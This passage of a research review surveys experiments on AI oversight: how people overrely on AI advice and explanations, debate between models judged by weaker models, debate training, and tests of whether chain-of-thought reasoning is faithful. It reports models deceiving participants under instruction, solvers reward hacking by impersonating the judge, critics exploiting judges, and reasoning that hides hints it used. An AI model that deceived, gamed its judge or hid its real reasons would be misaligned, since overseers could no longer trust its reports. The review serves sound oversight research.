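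Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational, so differences between the groups of raters may explain part of the change. The assistants also worked without web search, while the comparison models could search on two factual datasets, which supplied 39% of the items. On one of these datasets, candidate answers lowered accuracy by 26.3 points. An assistant may therefore have given bad advice on a question the comparison model got right, or good advice on one it got wrong, so the error correction rate is an imperfect measure of overreliance. Because each kind of help used a different model, the study can't show which kind is better.

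Still, the pattern agrees with other experiments. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, people who saw a model's two best answers adopted wrong ones more often than not. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment with an AI that was right 75% of the time, tested different ways of breaking the AI's advice into parts. Results differed between these ways almost exactly as they would have if some had made people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was right.

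### Explanations people prefer and explanations they can check

Developers might try to improve AI help by asking users which explanations they prefer. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) compared people's preferences with how well they found errors in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* They had GPT-5 solve problems in arithmetic, factual research and logic, and present its reasoning in six formats. They kept only the problems it solved correctly in every format, then inserted one error into some solutions. Fifty people, recruited through announcements in university classes, looked for the errors and later said which format they preferred.

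| Format | Preferred it overall | Saw an error in correct reasoning | Found the step with the inserted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Most common answer from several attempts, with its steps | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
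| A general template, then the solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

The plan was the most popular format, but people using it found the error only 57.1% of the time, compared with 95.5% for plain steps. Plans and templates made it a little easier to see where the reasoning changed direction. They did not help people agree on which step mattered most, which is closer to what a person needs to know to decide where to check.

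People's preferences were partly right. More people said errors were easiest to locate in the series of smaller problems than in any other format, and it came second on that measure, but its weakness was false alarms. Each format had only about 50 judgements, split between correct and altered reasoning, so the gap between 7.7% and 20.8% may be about two false alarms against five. Each participant also saw all six versions of the same problem, so a correct version could have given away the error in another. The study is therefore better evidence that preference and performance can differ than that plain steps are the best format.

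*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a similar mismatch. People rated explanations of a model's verdict, or of its uncertainty, as more helpful than no explanation, but overreliance did not differ significantly between the groups.

An explanation can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 students visual puzzles that asked for the missing panel of a pattern, and revealed an AI's help in stages. Accuracy was 37.0% before any help, 49.8% after students saw the AI's answer, and 48.8% after they saw its explanation. Average confidence at the same three stages was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81 on a five-point scale.

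The team then gave similar puzzles to five groups of 20 students. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles and wrong on four. Students who read a language model's explanation corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, while students who saw the probability of each option corrected 37.5%. This is limited evidence against explanations, because the differences in error correction between the types of help were not statistically significant in the paper's August 2026 revision (*p* = .055). The explanations also came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the probabilities came from a network trained on these puzzles, so the two groups were correcting different mistakes.

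Explanations did much better on logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Four more groups of 20 students each answered ten questions, and the AI was again right on six.

| What students saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Corrected it when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
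| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model's explanations helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. People who saw them were the only group to beat the AI's own 60% accuracy, although they still missed more than half of its mistakes. Their advantage in overall accuracy was statistically significant, but the evidence on error correction is harder to assess. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic for both, which may be a copying mistake.

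One of their suggestions is that a written explanation suits a written argument. A student can compare each step with the question and notice one that doesn't follow, whereas someone checking a visual puzzle has to translate the explanation back into shapes and positions. But the two experiments also used different models, and the explanations may have differed in quality, so the results can't show that the type of task made the difference.

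*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) offers some support from another kind of task. Its chatbot made claims about data and attached citations that opened a window showing the steps and results behind each claim. People appeared to rate wrong claims as less accurate with these citations than with computer code or no explanation. The researchers think the steps were easier to follow than the code. They measured how accurate the claims seemed to people but did not measure whether people made better decisions.

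These experiments suggest that help works when the reader can verify it. DeepMind's raters could compare a quotation with the sentence they were checking, and the law school questions contained everything needed to test an argument. Someone who reads a short reason for an unfamiliar claim about another culture has nothing to compare it with. But being checkable isn't enough, since students could also check the experts' explanations of the same logic questions, and those helped much less than the model's. None of these studies changed only how easy the help was to verify, so this interpretation is reasonable but still needs a direct test.

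### Assistants that are always wrong

People who can't check an explanation might still learn from experience whether to trust the assistant that wrote it. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this with psychology undergraduates in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Participants answered 30 difficult two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, it was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, so the researchers could measure how much its earlier accuracy affected its influence.

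| Experiment | Told the right answer after each question? | Persuaded by an assistant that had always been right | Persuaded by an assistant that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3, conversations only | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3, conversations only | No | 38% | 48% |

The assistant's record mattered only when participants learned the right answers. Without that feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times (the gap between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant). Participants who got no feedback did say afterwards that the always-wrong assistant made more mistakes, rating it 4.0 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.0 for the always-right one.

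Experiment 3 is the strongest test because it randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. It also gave the assistant the hardest task. On the last question, the assistant always argued against the correct answer that each participant had been most confident in (95% on average). Even so, when people had received feedback, an assistant with a perfect record talked 67% of them out of their correct answers. Feedback therefore protects people from an assistant that is usually wrong, but it can make them vulnerable to one that is wrong only when nobody checks.

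Much of the persuasion came from the arguments. In Experiment 3, a conversation persuaded 42% of participants, while a bare statement of which answer was correct persuaded 17%. In a fourth experiment, people followed model advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

People were somewhat sensitive to the truth. In the first conversation, before the assistant had a track record, it persuaded 84% of the participants it disagreed with when it was right and 57% when it was wrong (Experiments 1 and 2 combined). Participants had answered these questions confidently. On the final questions in those experiments, which they knew least about, true and false arguments worked equally well. This fits the idea that people need some knowledge of their own to check an argument against.

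Participants worked under harsher conditions than most raters do. The model had instructions to deceive, and participants had at most five minutes per conversation and weren't allowed to look anything up. A rater with a search engine could catch some of these falsehoods, but supervisors often won't get feedback on the answers they most need help with.

### Expert teams checking published research

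All these studies used students or online workers, who may lack the knowledge to question a model. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested AI help in a large randomised experiment with people who had relevant training. They divided 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, into 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to check a published social science article. The articles were written by people, but the task resembles checking a long, technical AI answer.

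Some teams worked without AI, and others could use ChatGPT however they liked. The AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT and weren't allowed to read the article, data or code themselves. Every team tried to reproduce selected results with the original data and code, looked for coding errors, and proposed further statistical tests of the article's conclusions. An error that could affect those conclusions, such as a wrongly defined variable, counted as major.

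| | People only | People using ChatGPT | Led by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Proposed two good further tests | 29 of 33 teams | 30 of 35 teams | 22 of 35 teams |

Letting teams of researchers use ChatGPT as they liked made no significant difference to how often or how quickly they reproduced the results. In later discussion groups, people from these teams nevertheless said it had sped up their work. They had used it for small jobs, such as finding files and writing routine code, and made the main decisions themselves.

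They also found fewer than half as many major errors as the teams without AI (*p* = .006). The difference in minor errors was not significant, and there was no sign that using AI made teams report more false errors. The gap in major errors may depend on the setting, since teams without AI that used the statistics program Stata found significantly more of them than every other group. Participants became co-authors regardless of how well they did, so some may not have tried very hard.

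Brodeur and colleagues did not establish why AI users missed more major errors. One possible reason is that a team can verify a reproduced result more easily than a search for errors. A team knows it has reproduced a result when its number matches the article's, so it can tell when ChatGPT's code has failed. It has no similar way to know that it has overlooked a wrongly defined variable, and a ChatGPT summary that doesn't mention the problem may make the code look sound.

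The experiment took place between February and November 2024, with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the 37% for AI-led teams is weak evidence about current systems. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that newer agents can do this work. Better agents would presumably also help people reproduce results, but it's unclear whether those people would notice more of the errors the agents miss.

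## Experiments with a weaker model as the judge

Large experiments with people, like the one by Brodeur and colleagues, are expensive. Researchers who study debate often avoid the cost by using a language model as the judge, usually one weaker than the debaters. In an early test from 2018, two models saw an image of the number 5. One argued that it was a 5 and the other that it was a 6, and they took turns revealing pixels to a weaker model that acted as the judge. According to Quanta Magazine, the judge named the right number 89% of the time after six rounds, compared with about 59% when it saw random pixels.

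### Why researchers use a model instead of a person

Training requires far more verdicts than people can supply. In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) used 512 debates in each training step, so a run of 100 steps needed 51,200 verdicts. At five minutes per verdict, a person would need more than 4,000 hours. With a model as the judge, the run cost about $250. Researchers can also change one rule and rerun thousands of debates with the same judge.

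In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton (2026) point out that an AI agent's attempt at one long task can run to millions of tokens, too many for a person to judge quickly. They expect developers to use current models to judge the next generation during training, while people design the rules and audit the results.

If developers use a model as the judge in practice, an experiment with a model judge tests the kind of judge they will use. If the model stands in for a person, the results apply to people only if people would make similar mistakes and learn from the same arguments. Carro and colleagues' findings give reason to doubt this, because the same debates helped people but few of the models.

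A judge's tendencies can also distort a result. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that the model judge in an earlier study had agreed with a lone consultant about 90% of the time. His team therefore trained a judge with better-calibrated confidence for its own experiment.

### Nine sets of questions

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on two-option questions from nine datasets. In three, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. In five others, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters, so a weaker judge's only disadvantage was ability. The ninth used images that everyone could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro served as the debaters and consultants, and four models each served as judge.

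Judges were more accurate with debate than with ordinary consultancy on all the tasks, but ordinary consultancy is an easy baseline. A judge that answers the question by itself is harder for debate to beat.

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, text hidden from judge | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, the weakest | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = .037) |
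| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (*p* = .1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, same model as the debaters | Better | Worse |

On tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, Kenton and colleagues considered the two middle judges the most informative, because Gemma was probably too weak to learn from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. Debate helped the two middle judges slightly or not at all. On tasks with a hidden text, every judge did best when it was allowed to read the text. Debate therefore helped mainly by giving the judge information it lacked.

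The researchers also tested open consultancy and debates in which one side argued for the model's preferred answer. A lone consultant persuaded judges about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but accepted slightly fewer of the right ones. As before, the higher error correction rate did not come with higher average accuracy, which was often lower than with open consultancy because the model's preferred answer was usually right.

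Cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. In 11 of 12 debates on logic problems that Gemini 1.5 Pro judged wrongly, its own logical errors caused the mistake. The honest debater had often identified the flaw correctly, but the judge couldn't follow the objection.

### When a critique helps

Elasky and colleagues studied what makes an objection useful to a weaker judge. In their version of debate, a *proposer* writes a program or solves a visual logic puzzle. A *critic*, another copy of the same model, decides whether the answer is right and explains why. The judge sees the problem, the answer and the critique, and labels the answer right or wrong. Because the critic may agree with the proposer, one commenter objected that this was a way of improving a grader, not an adversarial debate.

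The first experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added competition mathematics. Most answers were right, so a judge could appear accurate by accepting everything. The researchers therefore averaged two scores, one for correct answers and one for wrong ones. The score for correct answers is

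2 × (correct answers accepted) / (correct answers + answers accepted)

and the score for wrong answers does the same with wrong answers and rejections. A judge that accepted every answer from Claude Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time but would score only 0.378.

| Task | Debater and judge | Answer only | Answer and its defence | Answer and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
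| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
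| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues report that full debate beat consultancy, in which the judge sees an answer and a defence of it, in five of the eight rows. In one of those five, gpt-oss on mathematics, the judge did just as well when it saw only the answer. Debate beat consultancy there because the defence in consultancy misled the judge, so debate clearly improved on the bare answer in only four rows.

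Rebuttals hardly changed the judges' verdicts. In the code and logic pairings where debate helped, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. Most of the benefit came from the first critique, which made judges accept fewer wrong answers.

A critique helped when the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone. It wasn't enough for the critic to be better at checking answers than at producing them, since that was true of every debater. In the two code pairings where debate didn't help, the critic and judge were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

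### Verification and testimony

The judge also has to use the critique well. It can test the objection against the problem, or it can treat the critique as *testimony*, summarising what each side said and choosing between them without checking.

In one example from Elasky and colleagues, the task was to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*. The proposer's program rejected a request only if *s* was less than *n*, but the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge tried the sample inputs and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a case that would fail. The judge then worked out the minimum for itself, tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, saw that the sum must be at least 5, and rejected the program.

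In the other example, the critic correctly said that a program failed when *n* = 0. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, confidently rejected the objection after drawing up a table that wrongly showed the program having a special rule for that case.

The researchers reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often judges had done their own checking. In the three code and logic pairings where debate helped, judges checked in 91% to 100% of these verdicts when a critic was present. The rate was lower with debate than with consultancy for both gpt-oss-20B (31% versus 82%) and Qwen3-4B (53% versus 67%).

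These rates cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show how often a mistaken critic misled the judge. Elasky and colleagues later found that one of the more successful judges, Qwen3.5-35B, had a recall (the share of relevant cases it identified) of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of this drop is expected, since the questions critics get wrong are probably harder. Still, the researchers concluded that much of debate's benefit probably came from judges "rubber stamping" a critic that was better than they were. Bowman's participants may have improved their MMLU scores in much the same way.

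Letting a judge check a few facts may make its judgments worse. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* (2026) describes a small experiment with debates about fictional worlds. A model judge that could ask a limited number of yes-or-no questions about the facts did worse on average than one that could ask none.

### Debate as a training method

These experiments test whether a debate helps a judge label an answer. Training on the judge's verdicts can also teach the debaters what persuades the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* tested this in 2024 with debates about stories the judge couldn't read. Judges' accuracy was four percentage points higher after the debaters were trained. Training consultants, who argue alone, brought no such gain. The researchers assigned each debater a side, so the experiment couldn't show whether training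 improves a model's own answers.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in the paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested exactly that. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, works like RLHF except that a model's verdicts replace human ratings. A round of their debate training went as follows:

1. The *solver*, a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, received a difficult mathematics problem and wrote a solution. Its private reasoning stayed hidden from the other participants.
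2. The *critic*, which was the same model with different instructions, read the solution and wrote a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. In some experiments, the solver wrote a rebuttal.
4. The judge, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read the exchange and voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solver, it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.
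5. The training algorithm updated the shared model in both roles. The judge never changed.

The baseline had no critic, so the judge read only the solution. A third version rewarded the solver according to an answer key, which gave a rough upper limit. The researchers otherwise used the key only to measure accuracy.

| What determined the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | What happened later in training |
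|---|---|---|
| Judge reading the solution alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell |
| Judge reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key ((74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45). Kenton and colleagues consider this two-point gain less important than debate's stability. In the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, which is reward hacking. Developers without an answer key couldn't see this, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

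The baseline solver learned to add commentary that impersonated the judge or a critic, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's evaluations also became shorter and more superficial. With a critic present, the solver didn't learn to add such commentary, and the judge remained about as good at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

The evidence comes from three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with the answer key. The paper estimates a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate training also used a learning rate four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower learning could delay reward hacking, so the critic may not explain all of the stability.

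### What the critic learns

The critic earned a reward only for persuading the judge that the solver was wrong. Critics told to be honest and confirm correct solutions ended up behaving like critics told to attack. They found real gaps in the reasoning but also raised trivial complaints. In preliminary runs without a word limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues think that training on debate will lead players to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

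Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a critic that argues for its side regardless of the truth, because developers keep only the solver's first answer after training. They are less comfortable with the word limit, since a short critique may not be enough to explain a subtle mistake.

Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on competition mathematics, with Llama 3.1 8B as the weaker judge. The proposer became more accurate than one trained without a critic, though less accurate than one trained with an answer key. The debaters also learned to exploit the judge, but the proposer kept improving even as the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. This was possible because training compared several attempts at the same problem, so correct attempts only had to do better than wrong ones. Wells and colleagues present the result as an illustration because it comes from a single random seed and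 they put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts.

It is unclear whether the critic needs training. In preliminary runs, Kenton's team found that untrained critics did no better than the baseline. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) suggests that an untrained critic can help. The group imitated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting the most successful ones. On programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's verdict alone lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed the decline. Selecting the best critiques as well made no clear difference. But the main experiment used only 28 questions, and training can teach a model a trick that works on every question, while selecting among existing solutions can't.

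Rebuttals may also matter more during training than they did in Elasky's experiments. Kenton's team weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Accuracy then held up best with a rebuttal, less well with a critique alone and worst with no critic. With the normal judge, a rebuttal gave no advantage. Arcadia Alignment found that rebuttals helped on programming and logic puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs.

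Mathematics is convenient for testing debate because it has answer keys, but it fits the theory of debate poorly. A solution can contain a bad step and still reach the right answer, as Elasky and colleagues often saw in pilot debates. Kenton's judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, and finding a real flaw in the reasoning wasn't enough to determine that. The judge might still have to solve the problem itself, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

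### Why short debates are a limited test

These debates were all short. Irving told Reed, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours in June 2026, that models can't get beyond a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning before their accuracy decays. Irving expects superintelligent models to sustain exchanges of dozens or hundreds of points, as people can, and concludes that current experiments are "not in the right regime yet". He gave no measurements, but errors would accumulate quickly even if each turn were fairly reliable. If each turn had an independent 90% chance of being sound, a three-turn debate would be entirely sound 73% of the time, and a ten-turn debate 35% of the time.

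The theory depends on those later turns. In the calculation with 1,024 steps, the debaters needed ten halvings to reach one step that the judge could check. If their exchange broke down after three halvings, 128 steps would still be in dispute. The experiments with models mostly test the simpler question of whether one or two objections help a judge who can already see the whole answer.

This also makes the weak results for rebuttals hard to interpret. One critique may be enough for a short program or puzzle, or current models may not be able to make good use of another turn. If obfuscated arguments don't appear in these tests, that isn't reassuring either, because a short exchange leaves little room to build one.

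### Findings that still need human judges

Experiments with model judges can show that training against a fixed judge leads to exploitation, and that one set of rules resists it better than another, but not how much a critique would help a person. The judges that accepted a stronger critic's claims without checking them resemble Jain and colleagues' raters, who trusted a verdict more when it came with reasons. But the judges and raters may not be swayed on the same questions or by the same kinds of critique.

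Researchers also need to know whether arguments that fool a model would fool people. The pilot study of prover-verifier training suggested some overlap, but it was small and flawed. Kenton's word limits worked for one model judge, but people might need longer critiques to understand a mistake, or might be misled by shorter ones. A critic trained with the answer key learned to recognise wrong solutions but was slow to learn how to convince the model judge of the truth, and people might be easier or harder to convince than that judge.

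Human judgement matters most for tasks with no answer key, such as choosing a research direction or weighing competing values. Wells and colleagues suggest training the model judge to agree with people on a small set of debates. That can work where people judge well, but on harder questions developers would have to hope the judge generalises correctly. Wells and colleagues think studies of people judging hard debates with AI help may be a better way to investigate large capability gaps.

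One such study could have people judge transcripts that debate training already produces, some from early in training and some from late, on problems with known answers. They would not know which transcripts were which. If their accuracy fell on the late debates while the model judge's held steady, the training would have protected the model judge from being misled, but not the people it replaced.

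## Tests of whether explanations match a model's reasoning

A critique can help a judge reject a wrong answer even if it has nothing to do with how the critic noticed the mistake. Most of the experiments so far measured judges' verdicts without examining what happened inside the model. The second half of DeepMind's plan, making explanations match the model's actual reasoning, therefore needs separate tests.

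### Three qualities that can come apart

Besides being faithful to what produced the answer, an explanation can be *plausible*, meaning that it sounds right to a reader, and *useful*, meaning that it improves the reader's decision. Suppose a model wrongly tells a doctor that a patient has heart disease, and the patient's age is what tipped the answer. Each of these explanations has only one of the three qualities:

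- A complete copy of the model's parameters is faithful, since it contains everything that turned the patient's details into an answer. The doctor can't read it.
- A paragraph about the patient's chest pain is plausible, and it persuades the doctor to accept the wrong diagnosis. The model would have given the same answer without the chest pain.
- A claim that left-handed people usually have heart disease is useful, because it is so odd that the doctor orders another test and finds the mistake. It doesn't sound right, and it isn't the real reason.

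Researchers can measure plausibility by asking readers what they think of an explanation, though readers don't always find the most errors in the formats they prefer. They can measure usefulness by scoring readers' decisions. They also need to test faithfulness, because a plausible but unfaithful explanation may give people unjustified confidence and hide the ways a model fails, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* points out. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody can yet read a model's reasons directly from the numbers inside it. Most tests therefore change something and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the explanation would lead a reader to expect.

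### Hints that go unmentioned

In a hint test, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, first without a hint and then with one, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. Researchers usually check for this in the *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

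The best-known results come from Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the study added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA, a graduate-level science test. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Training models on correct answers raised these rates a little, but they soon levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

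Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, some from early 2026. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the grader, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size barely predicted its rate.

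DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double its rate in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the grader used a broader definition of acknowledgement. Changing only the grader also changed the scores. The second column of figures comes from a program that searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to three other models.

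| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to keywords and three models |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

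The keyword search counted almost any mention of a professor's belief, while Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on it. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little unless readers know which hint and grader were used. The gap between the reasoning and the final answer is clearer. By a rough keyword count, models acknowledged the hint in their reasoning 87.5% of the time but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time, so a person who read only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

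A model may also leave out a hint for harmless reasons. Any readable account of a large computation has to omit something, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones. A hint for B might lead a model to write good arguments for B, which then lead it to answer B. Those arguments would be part of the real cause of the answer even if they never mentioned the hint. Zaman and Srivastava estimated how much of a hint's effect passed through the written reasoning, and found that some of it did even when the reasoning didn't mention the hint.

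They also had three small models answer each question many times. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. But a reader normally sees only one attempt, and if each attempt independently had just a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, that would be enough to produce this result. For the other two kinds of hint, extra attempts made little difference, so incompleteness can't explain all the omissions.

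Hint tests may also become less informative as models stop following the hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call this the "vanishing signal problem" and quote Anthropic's 2025 admission that it had no viable dedicated tests of reasoning faithfulness. The models that Young tested still switched to the hinted answer between 20% and 45% of the time on average, and Qwen3.5-27B, one of the newer ones, had the highest rate. Researchers can also find unfaithful reasoning without planting a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that gave the same answer to contradictory questions, such as "yes" to both "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?", with a different argument each time.

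### Reasoning that researchers cut or alter

Intervention tests ask whether the written reasoning affects the answer at all. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) introduced several:

- Researchers cut the reasoning short and ask for an answer. If it stays the same, the missing part may not have mattered.
- They insert a mistake. If the model really relies on the text, the mistake should often change its answer.
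- They replace the reasoning with a row of dots. If accuracy is as good as before, the model needed only the extra computing time and not the content.

The dots didn't improve accuracy, so extra time alone didn't explain why reasoning helped. Smaller models often relied on their reasoning more than larger ones did, and models relied on it less for easier sums. Someone who already knows the answer can write out the steps without needing them, and the same may be true of a model.

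Tests that alter a model's reasoning are hard to interpret because the model would not have written the altered text. A model may notice an inserted mistake, correct it and keep its original answer, which the test would count as evidence that the reasoning didn't matter. If altering the last line changes the answer, this may show only that the model copies that line. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that models tended to follow the answer stated in the text when their own correct calculation gave a different one.

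These flaws become more serious if developers train models on the tests. *CRoS* (2026) compared models rewarded for correct answers with models rewarded for doing well on intervention tests. Rewarding models for changing their answers after a cut to their reasoning reduced its average length from 1,890 tokens to 350, and less of what remained was informative. Rewarding them for changing their answers after a mistake was inserted reduced the share of reasoning that contained any self-correction from 18% to 12%. The models had become easier to derail, which can raise scores without improving the explanations.

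A gentler method is to keep the model's own words and let it continue from different points many times. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of a step as

importance = Pr(same final answer | reasoning up to and including the step) − Pr(same final answer | reasoning before the step)

Each probability is an estimate from 50 continuations. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in setting up the problem, and the probability didn't change. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rose from 52% to 94%. The two sentences look similar, but only the second led the model to find its mistake.

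Only about 2% of the steps that a small model wrote for mathematics problems mattered to the answer. Other models were poor at identifying these steps from the text. Du and colleagues trained some models specifically for this task and checked the 0.5% of steps that those models ranked highest. When the final answer was wrong, 55% to 60% of those steps mattered, but when it was right, only 8% to 16% did. The study didn't test people. If people have the same trouble, a supervisor with time to read only a few steps can't count on choosing the ones that decided the answer.

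The measure can give a logically necessary step a score of zero because the model would almost certainly have written something equivalent anyway. Its results also complicate the hint tests. When Du and colleagues asked a model to judge moral disputes, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that mattered. After they added a hint, which the model followed 95% of the time, the share fell to 15%. A response could therefore pass a hint test by mentioning the hint even though none of its steps mattered, including the one that mentioned it.

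### Predicting what a model will do next

If an explanation gives the real reason for an answer, it should help a reader predict what the model will do in a similar case. *Simulatability* is how much an explanation improves such predictions. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and a related question, and predicts how the model will answer the second question, first without the explanation and then with it. Mayne and colleagues divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

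gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 87%, the gain is 7/20, or 35%.

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), an early automated version of this test, used yes-or-no questions on twelve topics, such as moral dilemmas and power-seeking. It avoided questions with objective answers, because an explanation that taught calculus well would help a reader predict a model's calculus answers without revealing anything about the model. GPT-4 read ten similar questions with the model's answers and explanations, then predicted the model's answer to a new question. Averaged over all topics, none of the four kinds of explanation improved its predictions compared with no explanation.

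Mayne and colleagues got a better result with 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used 7,000 pairs of similar cases from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease and employees leaving their jobs. In most datasets, the two cases in a pair differed in at most two details. Five other models made the predictions. Explanations helped for every model tested, with gains of 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. But 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong prediction.

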